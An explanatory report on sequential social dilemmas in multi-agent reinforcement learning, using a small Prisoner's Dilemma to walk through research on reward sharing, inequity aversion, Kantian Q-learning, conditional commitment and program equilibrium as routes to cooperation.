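# Sequential social dilemmas and learned commitment: how self-interested AI agents can reach Pareto-efficient outcomes

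## Sequential social dilemmas and Pareto efficiency

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each has a private reason not to. Game theorists have mostly studied social dilemmas using games in which each player makes one choice, to cooperate or to defect. In a sequential social dilemma, the same conflict is spread over time. Agents take many actions, such as moving, gathering, chasing and waiting, and only an agent's behavior as a whole shows whether it cooperated.

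These games matter in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. When several such programs share an environment and each pursues its own reward, they often learn behaviour that leaves them all with less reward than they could have had. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving agents a stake in each other's rewards, by letting them make binding promises (which changes the game), and by having each agent account for how its behaviour affects what the others learn.

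### One game, four outcomes

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, and this report uses a version with small payoffs as its running example. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In all four cells, a player receives 2 points for each co-player who cooperates, plus 1 point if it defects, minus 3. Two cooperators get 2 − 3 = −1 each, and two defectors get 1 − 3 = −2 each. A lone defector gets 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the other player gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

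The rule also shows why defection is dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the co-player does. A player controls only the 1 point for defecting, because the 2 points depend on the co-player. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can be better off without somebody else being worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are efficient, including both cases of one-sided exploitation. At (0, −3), the defector already has the highest payoff in the game, and any change that helps the victim lowers the defector's payoff. The game's only equilibrium is therefore its only inefficient outcome. Social welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is highest under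 mutual cooperation at −2, compared with −3 under exploitation and −4 under mutual defection. Pareto efficiency does not rank the efficient outcomes, so agents may well disagree over which one to reach.

Prisoner's Dilemmas are one kind of social dilemma among several. The usual notation writes R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, S for the "sucker" payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector, and T for the temptation payoff of that defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four conditions:

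1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R or P > S: there is a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

With R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0, the running example meets all four conditions, and greed and fear are each worth 1 point. Chicken has only greed, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Stag Hunt has only fear, because a player who was sure their partner would cooperate would want to cooperate too.

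### From single choices to policies

A dilemma that unfolds over time can be modeled as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The game has a set of states, such as the positions of everyone and everything on a map. At each step, every agent picks an action. The current state and the agents' joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. With a single agent, this is the ordinary Markov decision process of reinforcement learning. An agent often observes only part of the state, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed.

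An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 that receives −1 at every step has a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The closer γ is to 1, the more future rewards affect the agent's present choices.

Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies, because a Markov game has no action called "defect". They choose a behavioural quantity, such as aggressiveness, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. They then play the four pairings of a cooperative and a defecting policy from the same starting state and record the expected long-run returns. These returns form a two-by-two table of R, P, S and T, which they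 call an empirical payoff matrix. The Markov game, together with the two sets of policies, is a sequential social dilemma if this matrix satisfies the four conditions above for some starting states.

Whether a map is a dilemma in this sense depends on the policies being compared. The same map may be a dilemma for one pair of policy sets but not for another, so a researcher has to determine this by measurement.

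### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues applied the definition to two grid-world games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Either player can fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. Frequent firing counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and hunting alone counts as defection. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, and the reward is larger if both wolves are nearby.

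Each player had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The player took the action with the highest estimate, except when it moved at random to explore. The networks were tiny by present standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the Gathering results are for behaviour after 40 million steps of training.

In Gathering, players learned to fire at each other often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and they mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. This difference appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases. In Wolfpack, the wolves learned to hunt together more when the bonus for group captures was larger or the capture radius was wider. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes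 one found the prey and waited for the other.

To build the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies trained under plenty and aggressive ones trained under scarcity, and matched them against each other. Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival. Fear arose because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack also yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with Chicken and Stag Hunt.

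The two games could therefore have the same payoff matrix, but giving the players larger networks increased defection in Gathering and reduced it in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the skills involved. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder to learn than picking apples, so extra capacity helps the defector. In Wolfpack, extra capacity helps cooperation because coordinating with a partner is the hard skill. A payoff matrix lists what each policy is worth once an agent has learned it, but not how hard it is to learn. The reversal shows that the matrix leaves something out, though the explanation is plausible rather than proven because the experiment compared only two network sizes.

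### Naive learners

The players in these experiments were what later work calls naive learners. Each improved its own return while treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, explains when this assumption is valid. A learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem when the other agents' policies are frozen, but not when they are also learning, because its environment then changes in response to what everyone does.

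In the running game, suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 2p − 3 on average and defecting earns 2p − 2. Defecting is better by exactly 1 point for every p, so every accurate update moves a naive learner towards defection. The co-player is making the same updates. As its p falls from 1 to 0, the first learner loses 2 points, twice what it gained by switching to defection, and both players end at −2. The learning rule doesn't connect this loss with the learner's own behaviour, and in a game played once it shouldn't, since the two players choose independently.

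### What repetition makes possible

If the same two agents play repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, each can punish the other's defection later. Tit-for-tat, the classic strategy for doing this, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. In the running game, defecting once against a tit-for-tat player gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, when that player retaliates. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if 2γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/2.

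Grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects forever. Always cooperating with it returns −1/(1 − γ), while always defecting returns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, or −2γ/(1 − γ) in total. The threshold is again 1/2. The thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat can differ, however. In an example of Garrido-Merchán's with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2 for grim trigger but 2/3 for tit-for-tat, because a single round of retaliation is too mild to deter a less patient agent.

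The folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved for discounted games in 1986, describes which payoffs repetition can support. It applies to infinitely repeated games in which the players see each other's past actions and share a source of random numbers. Each player has a minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. For any combination of average payoffs that some mixture of outcomes could produce and that gives every player strictly more than its minmax payoff, there is an equilibrium that delivers it if the players are patient enough. This requires that these combinations form a region of full dimension, which for two players means an area and not just a line. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, which means that the players would find it worthwhile to carry out the threats that support it.

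In the running game, the minmax payoff is −2, since a player can always get at least that by defecting. Patient players can therefore sustain average payoffs of (−1, −1) in equilibrium. They can also sustain averages close to (−0.5, −2), where both agents cooperate in about half the rounds and one exploits the other in the rest. The exploited agent accepts this because mutual defection would leave it slightly worse off. Even an inefficient outcome such as (−1.9, −1.9) can be sustained. Permanent exploitation is efficient but cannot be sustained, because the victim would get −3 and can secure −2 by defecting. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium.

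Garrido-Merchán concludes that it is almost uninformative to report learners "reaching an equilibrium" in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The equilibrium they reach depends on the learning rule, and the equilibria available depend on the discount factor and on memory. Agents without memory of past rounds can sustain only mutual defection. The Gathering players chose actions based only on their current view, which may be why patience did not help them cooperate. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily, since the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Patience supports cooperation by making agents give more weight to future losses from retaliation. Without retaliation, it can just as well support aggression.

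### When independent learners do reach good outcomes

Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, learners may not find it or stay there. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions under which a joint policy is stable for independent learners, meaning that learners who start close enough to it will return to it. Their analysis covers agents that keep a table of action values and agents that adjust action probabilities directly. The conditions require that, in every situation an agent can observe, the action its policy prescribes is strictly better than any alternative, given what the others do.

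Geng and colleagues worked mainly with the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c points so that the other player gains b points. The game used throughout this report is a version with b = 2 and c = 1, and with 2 points subtracted from each player's payoff, which doesn't change how the actions compare. Without memory, mutual defection is the only policy pair that passes the test. However, two identical learners that start with optimistic estimates can cooperate most of the time without reaching a true equilibrium, if they explore on fewer than about 29 per cent of moves. Whenever their estimates begin to favour defection, both switch to it, but its estimated value drops quickly because they are now defecting against each other, and they switch back. Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration, and it disappears when the learners explore more.

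With memory of the previous round the picture improves a little. For the running game their conditions come out as follows, when exploration is rare:

| Policy of both agents | Rule | Stable under learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect whatever happened | Yes, for every γ |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate only if both cooperated last round | Yes, if γ > 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate if both did the same thing last round | No; it would need γ > 1 |
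| Tit-for-tat | Copy the co-player's last action | No |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever happened | No |

The stability result for tit-for-tat is consistent with the threshold of 1/2 calculated earlier, because the two calculations cover different situations. The threshold determines whether an agent should start defecting when both agents have cooperated so far. The stability test also covers what an agent should do after its co-player defects, which exploring agents do by accident. Tit-for-tat retaliates, which gains it 1 point now but loses it 2 in the next round. An agent patient enough to cooperate in the first place would do better not to retaliate, so learning moves it away from tit-for-tat towards unconditional cooperation, which other agents can exploit.

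Grim trigger passes the test but is fragile in practice, because after one slip the two agents defect until both happen to cooperate in the same round. If the agents explore on a tenth of their moves, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers much better, since both agents return to cooperating after they defect together. But its punishment lasts only one round, and the defector loses only b − c. In the running game that is 1 point, the same amount the defector gained. The strategy works only where the benefit of cooperation is more than twice the cost.

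In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that began as defectors moved to win-stay, lose-shift on average over 100 runs. Random noise in small samples of experience helped them leave mutual defection. The benefit was five times the cost, and the discount factor γ was 0.999. The result was similar in a game closer to a sequential social dilemma, where mutual cooperation keeps the environment productive and any defection degrades it. With benefits of 5 and 2 in the two states and a cost of 1, even unconditional cooperation is stable in this game once γ exceeds 1/3. In both games mutual defection is stable too, so whether a pair ends up cooperating depends on its starting point and on chance.

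In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) studied one-shot matrix games with any number of selfish players, who adjust their strategies over many plays without knowing what the others want. They focused on mixed equilibria, in which the players randomise. Suppose that such an equilibrium, and every joint strategy near it, is free of destabilising forces however the players turn their own incentives into improvements. So and Ma proved that the equilibrium is then collectively rational in a local sense, meaning that, up to a qualification, no nearby joint change of strategy would make all the players better off.

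The theorem does not cover mutual defection, which is a pure equilibrium: each player has one best action and does not randomise. So and Ma state explicitly that learning can settle on collectively bad outcomes at pure equilibria, citing the Prisoner's Dilemma as the example. Defection is dominant in the running game, so there is no mixed equilibrium to which the theorem could apply.

So and Ma's result holds only for the "strategic" part of the payoffs, which is what remains after subtracting everything that a player's own choice cannot affect. In the running game, this subtraction removes the 2 points that each player receives when the other cooperates. It leaves only the 1 point for defecting, so mutual defection is the best possible outcome for both players when only the strategic part is counted. The learning rules that So and Ma analyse respond only to this part, so a naive learner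 will ignore the benefit that its cooperation brings to its co-player unless something makes that benefit count in its own return.

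## Cooperation through changed preferences

The most direct way to make a naive learner take account of its co-player's benefit is to include that benefit in the reward it learns from. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its co-player's reward and 1 − w on its own. In the running game, cooperating costs the agent 1 point and gives the co-player 2, so it changes the weighted reward by

−(1 − w) + 2w = 3w − 1

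Once w exceeds 1/3, the agent prefers to cooperate whatever its co-player does, because the net benefit it sees in cooperating does not depend on the co-player's action. A selfish agent likewise prefers to defect whatever its co-player does. At w = 1/2, for example, the agent values mutual cooperation at −1, cooperation by only one player at −1.5 (whichever player it is), and mutual defection at −2.

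This approach requires very little of the agents or their environment. It works in a game played once, and the agents need no memory or patience. Nobody has to detect or punish defection, or enforce promises. Each agent can be a naive learner with no model of how the others learn, because every accurate update now moves it towards cooperation. Researchers have also tried the approach with more than two players, mostly in groups of five to ten, and have run one related method with 200 agents.

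### Inequity aversion

An agent can also care about how its reward compares with the rewards of others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of such preferences in 1999, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, the utility of player i is

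U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The parameter α sets the penalty for being behind the others, and β the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two penalties envy and guilt. In the running game, an inequity-averse agent has these utilities:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
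|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 | −3 − 3α |
| **Agent defects** | −3β | −2 |

If β exceeds 1/3, the agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. It still prefers to defect against a defector, whatever the values of α and β. Two such agents face a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. So inequity aversion produces conditional cooperation in this game, whereas a fixed weight on the other's reward produces unconditional cooperation.

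In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different times, and an agent that eats an apple one step before its neighbour is not really better off. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which each agent can observe for every player:

e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here λ controls how fast past rewards fade. At each step, an agent learns from its own reward minus the two penalties, which now use e in place of r. Even a small β can matter, because a lead lasts for many steps. Suppose γλ is 0.95 and an agent that was level with the rest eats one apple. Its lead is 1 point, then 0.95, then about 0.9, and these leads add up to 20 points if nobody else eats. With β = 0.05, the penalties add up to 1 point, equal to the reward for the apple.

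Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two grid-world games where each apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer, and too much of it stops apples from growing. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents in both games can fire a beam that fines whoever it hits.

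Ordinary learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead solved the problem, but only if a large proportion of the group had it. When all five agents had it, two of them cleaned regularly and the collective return was high. Aversion to being behind did not help. In Harvest, a single agent averse to being behind could sustain the apple supply by fining those who took too many, though the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. Aversion to being ahead helped only a little in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

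The benefit of inequity aversion disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. This suggests that inequity aversion helps partly by immediately penalizing actions whose real harm comes much later. The researchers also expected the method to scale well to large populations, because it doesn't require agents to model their co-players.

More recent tests have been less favourable. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained the same kind of agent with proximal policy optimisation. In a seven-agent version of Harvest where a hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, the agents either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their mean collective return was −1,935. In a version of Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead stopped agents from eating at all, because an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead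 of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. The method also did worse in larger groups.

Mohamed and colleagues had more success with agents that never see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses this model to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. It also estimates what each of them will earn later, so it no longer misjudges the cleaner. Five inequity-averse agents of this kind each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, but their cooperation collapsed when they could see only part of the map.

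### Caring about the total and how it is divided

The most productive agents in that version of Cleanup valued each other's rewards. Together the five collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none, and two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The inequity-averse group collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but divided them almost equally.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two concerns in one utility function. For two agents with positive returns it is

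u = (a · R_self^ρ + (1 − a) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The coefficient a is the weight an agent puts on its own return. If ρ = 1, the function is the weighted average from the start of this section, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal returns. With a = 1/2 and ρ = 1/2, returns of 4 and 4 give a utility of 4, while returns of 8 and 0 give a utility of 2. Because the function uses returns, it also counts future rewards.

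Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a harder version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts fail. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs when they had combined preferences, compared with two of ten when they were inequity-averse. The gap was smaller in the standard version, with six runs against three. In the harder version, when agents were trained on the average of both rewards, one cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs. Together they earned 0.18 points per step, compared with 0.31 for pairs with combined preferences. Agents with combined preferences also did best in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed. Nearly all of these tests had only two players, so they provide little evidence about larger groups.

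### How much reward must agents exchange?

Caring about others comes in degrees, and Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, developed a way to measure how much of it a game requires. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

R′_i = s · R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ R_j

In their account, the agents agree to this exchange in advance by contract, but a designer could also write the formula into each agent's reward. The self-interest level s* is the largest share that agents can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. It cannot be lower than 1/n, the point at which every agent receives the average of all rewards. In the running game, s equals 1 − w, so agents cooperate if they keep less than 2/3.

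Adding players makes cooperation harder in some games but not in others. Suppose each player can contribute to a fund that is doubled and then split equally among all n players. Contributing is worthwhile only if s, the share of its own reward that each player keeps, is below 2/n, which is 1/2 for four players but 1/50 for a hundred. In a many-player version of the running example, where each cooperator gives 2 points to every co-player, the threshold stays at 2/3 for any n. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), reports both patterns, including dilemmas in which large groups may have to share almost all their rewards.

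Nobody can calculate s* directly for a complex Markov game, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training:

1. They train selfish agents, starting with one player and adding others until the group is complete.
2. They lower s in steps and continue training the same agents at each step.
3. They take the highest s at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best total they measured.

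The test is demanding because it starts with selfish agents, which have to abandon behaviour they have already learned. Willis and colleagues applied it to three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments that includes versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Mean total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 ≤ s* < 0.33 | 295 at s = 0.33; 540 at s = 0.29 |
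| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 ≤ s* < 0.29 | 4,173 at s = 0.29; 4,613 at s = 0.25 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because it is not a dilemma | Slightly lower with exchange |

Each agent splits the 70 or 75 per cent of its reward that it gives away among six co-players, so its own apple still counts about two and a half times as much as a co-player's in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. The threshold in the running game is also two to one. The estimates are rough because they come from five training runs per setting. For Clean Up, the researchers rejected s = 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06, which is below their significance threshold of 0.1 but above the more common 0.05.

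In Externality Mushrooms, red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A selfish agent therefore gains from eating green ones, because its co-players will later eat more of them too, so the game only looks like a dilemma. Agents that began training in the full group did not learn the long-term benefit of green mushrooms and ate red ones almost exclusively. Agents whose group grew one player at a time did learn it, and exchanging rewards brought them no further gain.

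In the other two games, agents trained at s* earned more than agents trained on the full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily tell which of its actions earned it reward if it keeps more of what it earns. In Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others collected. If the agents had cared about each other's rewards without transferring any, this cleaner would have earned nothing.

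### Kantian Q-learning

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) leaves the rewards unchanged but changes which experiences an agent learns from. Its agents look for the action that each would want everyone to take, which the economist John Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium. Like other Q-learning agents, a Kant-Q agent keeps a table of action values, but it updates the table only after steps in which all agents took the same action. It therefore needs only the state, its own reward, and whether the actions matched. In the running game, it compares −1 for everyone cooperating with −2 for everyone defecting, and never records the payoff of 0 for a lone defector.

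This restriction also removes the naive learner's problem of a changing environment. Other agents affect how often a Kant-Q agent updates its table, but not what it learns from an update. The agent is in effect solving a single-agent problem in which choosing an action means choosing it for everyone. Bharadwaj and colleagues proved that in any symmetric Markov game, if every entry receives enough updates, all agents' tables converge to the same values, which identify the best policy they could all share. In a class of one-shot games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result is also Pareto-efficient among outcomes without randomisation.

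In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate, while independent Q-learners learned to always defect. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the agents in a simulated fishery, where the remaining fish double every month up to a limit. With 200 agents, each Kant-Q agent caught 120 tons over twelve months, while independent learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. For this result, the Kant-Q agents had to share a random seed so that they all tried the same action at the same time during training. When they explored independently, their actions almost never matched, and they also caught 20 tons each.

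### Exploitation by selfish agents

The main objection to changing preferences is that the resulting agents are easy to exploit. In the running game, an agent with w above 1/3 cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner defects, so the cooperator gets −3 a round and the partner gets 0. With γ = 0.9, the cooperator's return is −30, compared with −20 if it had defected. Further learning doesn't help, because at w = 1/2 the agent values being exploited at −1.5 and mutual defection at −2, so neither it nor its partner has a reason to change. The pair stays at an outcome that is Pareto-efficient but gives all the gain to the exploiter.

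The developers who choose the agents' preferences then face the same dilemma. Suppose two developers each decide whether their agent will be selfish or will care about the other agent's reward. If each developer's payoff is what its agent earns, their choice has the same structure as the running game, with building a caring agent as the cooperative move. Each developer therefore does better by building a selfish agent, whatever the other developer chooses.

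Kant-Q agents have the same weakness. Against a constant defector, a Kant-Q agent never reaches mutual cooperation, so its estimate for cooperating stays at its random starting value, which Bharadwaj and colleagues drew from between 0 and 1. In the running game, the estimate for defecting would fall below zero, so the agent would keep cooperating and receive −3 each round.

One reply is that a single designer may control all the agents, leaving no selfish outsider to exploit them. Bharadwaj and colleagues recommend their method for copies of one AI system, such as a fleet drawing on a shared resource. They acknowledge that this reply does not apply to agents from different developers.

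Another reply is that some of these agents cooperate only conditionally. Inequity-averse agents defect against defectors in the running game, and in Harvest, agents averse to being behind fined those that took too much. However, Hughes and colleagues concede that agents averse only to being ahead are quite exploitable, which is why most of the group needs to be averse to being ahead in Cleanup. Wei and colleagues report that their agents also tend not to punish free riders.

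Inequity aversion also responds to who is ahead, and the player who is ahead isn't always the one who defected. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Fairness over Equality* by changing the running game so that the column player gets 5 points less in every cell. Neither player's selfish incentives change, but the column player is now behind in all four outcomes. It is 5 points behind if both cooperate and only 2 behind if it defects against a cooperator, so aversion to being behind gives it an additional reason to defect. The row player is always ahead, and if its β exceeds 1/3 it will cooperate even with a defector, because that narrows its lead from 5 points to 2.

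Demir and colleagues found similar behaviour in a ten-agent version of Harvest where half the agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. With a related preference for a fixed ratio between their own and others' rewards, they aimed their beam, which removes its target for 25 steps in this version, mainly at the high earners. Both problems largely disappeared when agents compared how well each was doing relative to its own best and worst results so far, and shared this information only with agents they could see. Even then, an agent has to treat relative success as a sign of defection, whereas a conditional commitment, which binds an agent to cooperate only if its co-player is bound too, depends directly on what the co-player has committed to do.

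## Unconditional and conditional commitment in game theory

A player can sometimes gain by giving up options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling quotes his early statement of this idea: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an opponent who knows this may decide not to attack.

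*Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) gives the example of two people who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other a concert. Each gets 3 points if they go together to their own favourite, 1 point if they go together to the other's, and nothing if they go alone. Whoever commits first gets their way. Once the boxing fan can only go to the boxing, the other gets 1 point for going along and nothing for going to the concert alone.

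### Giving up options in advance

Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, turned this idea into a general two-stage model. In the first stage, each player may rule out some of its own strategies. In the second, the players see which strategies remain and play the game with those. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, gives a small example in which ruling out a strategy helps. The row player earns 1 point more from action b than from action a, whatever the column player does. The column player only wants to match, and gets 2 points for matching on a and 1 for matching on b. Without commitment, both play b and get 1 point each. If the row player rules out b, the column player switches to a, and both get 2.

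This works because the column player's best reply depends on what the row player does. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the column player's best reply is always to defect. If the row player commits unconditionally to cooperating, the column player still defects, and the row player gets −3, 1 point less than it would have had without the commitment.

More elaborate restrictions don't help either. A player who keeps the option to defect will use it in the second stage, so a restriction matters only if it rules out defection. Choosing whether to rule out defection is therefore the same as choosing whether to cooperate, and the players face the original dilemma one stage earlier. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional promise by a single player leads to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

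An unconditional promise can do more to support cooperation when a game is repeated. In *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, Airiau and Sen (2006) let one player announce an irrevocable action each round before the other replies. A short-sighted partner defects against a promise to cooperate, but the exploited player then becomes less likely to repeat the promise, so a partner who looks further ahead has a reason to cooperate. Renou showed that commitment can also make efficient outcomes possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. A strategy for a repeated game can respond to earlier moves, so a promise to use certain strategies can already contain a condition.

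### Adding a condition

In the one-shot game, the condition has to be part of the promise. Suppose the row player promises to cooperate if the column player binds itself to the same promise, and to defect otherwise. The table compares this promise with the unconditional one, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| Column player's choice | Row player will cooperate whatever happens | Row player will cooperate only if the column player binds itself too |
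|---|---|---|
| Makes the same promise | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperates without a promise | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Defects without a promise | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

If the row player's promise is unconditional, the column player does best by defecting, which earns it 0. If the promise is conditional, the column player gets −1 by binding itself and at best −2 otherwise, so it binds itself. The condition also protects the row player. If the column player refuses and defects, the row player gets −2, the same as if it had made no offer.

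Making the conditional promise is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player makes the promise too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect without a promise will get −2 whether or not it makes a conditional promise.

### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional promises can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. In the running example, if both players commit to doing whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises. If one commits to matching the other, and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome fits. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, so no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. In 1971, Nigel Howard avoided such contradictions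 with an infinite hierarchy of rules, in which the rules at each level respond to those one level below, but his model found few applications.

Kalai and colleagues have a simpler solution. A promise may depend on the other player's promise, but not on the action that results from it. They define a conditional commitment device as a rule that names one action for every device the other player might choose. If D₁ and D₂ are the two players' sets of devices, a response function R assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices:

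R(d₁, d₂) = (action of player 1, action of player 2)

Because R covers every pair of devices directly, nobody has to work out one player's action before the other's. "I cooperate if you choose this same device" is a valid device, but "I do whatever you do" is not, because it does not determine what happens when both players choose it. The players choose their devices at the same time, so the arrangement is an ordinary game with devices as its strategies.

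The theorem states that, for any finite two-player game, a single set of commitment devices is enough to support in equilibrium essentially the same payoffs that the folk theorem for repeated games establishes for patient players. Here the game is played only once, so patience is irrelevant. In the running example, these payoffs include (−1, −1) and the unequal (−0.5, −2).

The lopsided case shows how the proof works. The players want to both cooperate half the time, and to have the row player exploit the column player the other half. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, a fallback action, and a contract describing this plan. If the contracts match, the rule adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Both players cooperate if the result is below 0.5, and only the column player cooperates if it is above 0.5. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves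 0.3, so both cooperate.

If one player draws its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number the other picks, so neither player can bias the lottery. If the contracts differ, both players take their fallback action, which here is to defect. A player who submits a different contract therefore gets at most −2.

The devices are also voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without committing. For every action, a player has a neutral device that takes that action whatever the other player chooses. The other player's devices must treat all these neutral devices alike, so they cannot respond to an uncommitted player's private choice of action. The other player therefore cannot use commitments to push an uncommitted player below its minmax payoff, which is −2 in the running game.

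Kalai and colleagues worked mainly with two players, but the technique extends to larger groups if the players who punish a deviator can coordinate their punishment. A harder problem is that the theorem supports so many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that people who can talk beforehand will fairly often choose the same contract, even if nothing they say is binding. Agents without a shared language may fail to do so, and agents that can talk may still want different contracts.

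### Program equilibrium

One concrete way to make a conditional promise is to write it as software. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and chooses an action. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If only one does, the program defects against the other player, who gets at most −2 in the running game. The circularity does not arise because the program only compares two texts and never has to predict what the other program will do.

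Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. They all submit the same program text, which contains an action for each player and a list of punishments for each possible deviator. When the program runs, it checks which player it is acting for and compares its text with the others. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out their parts of the punishment that holds the deviator to its minmax payoff.

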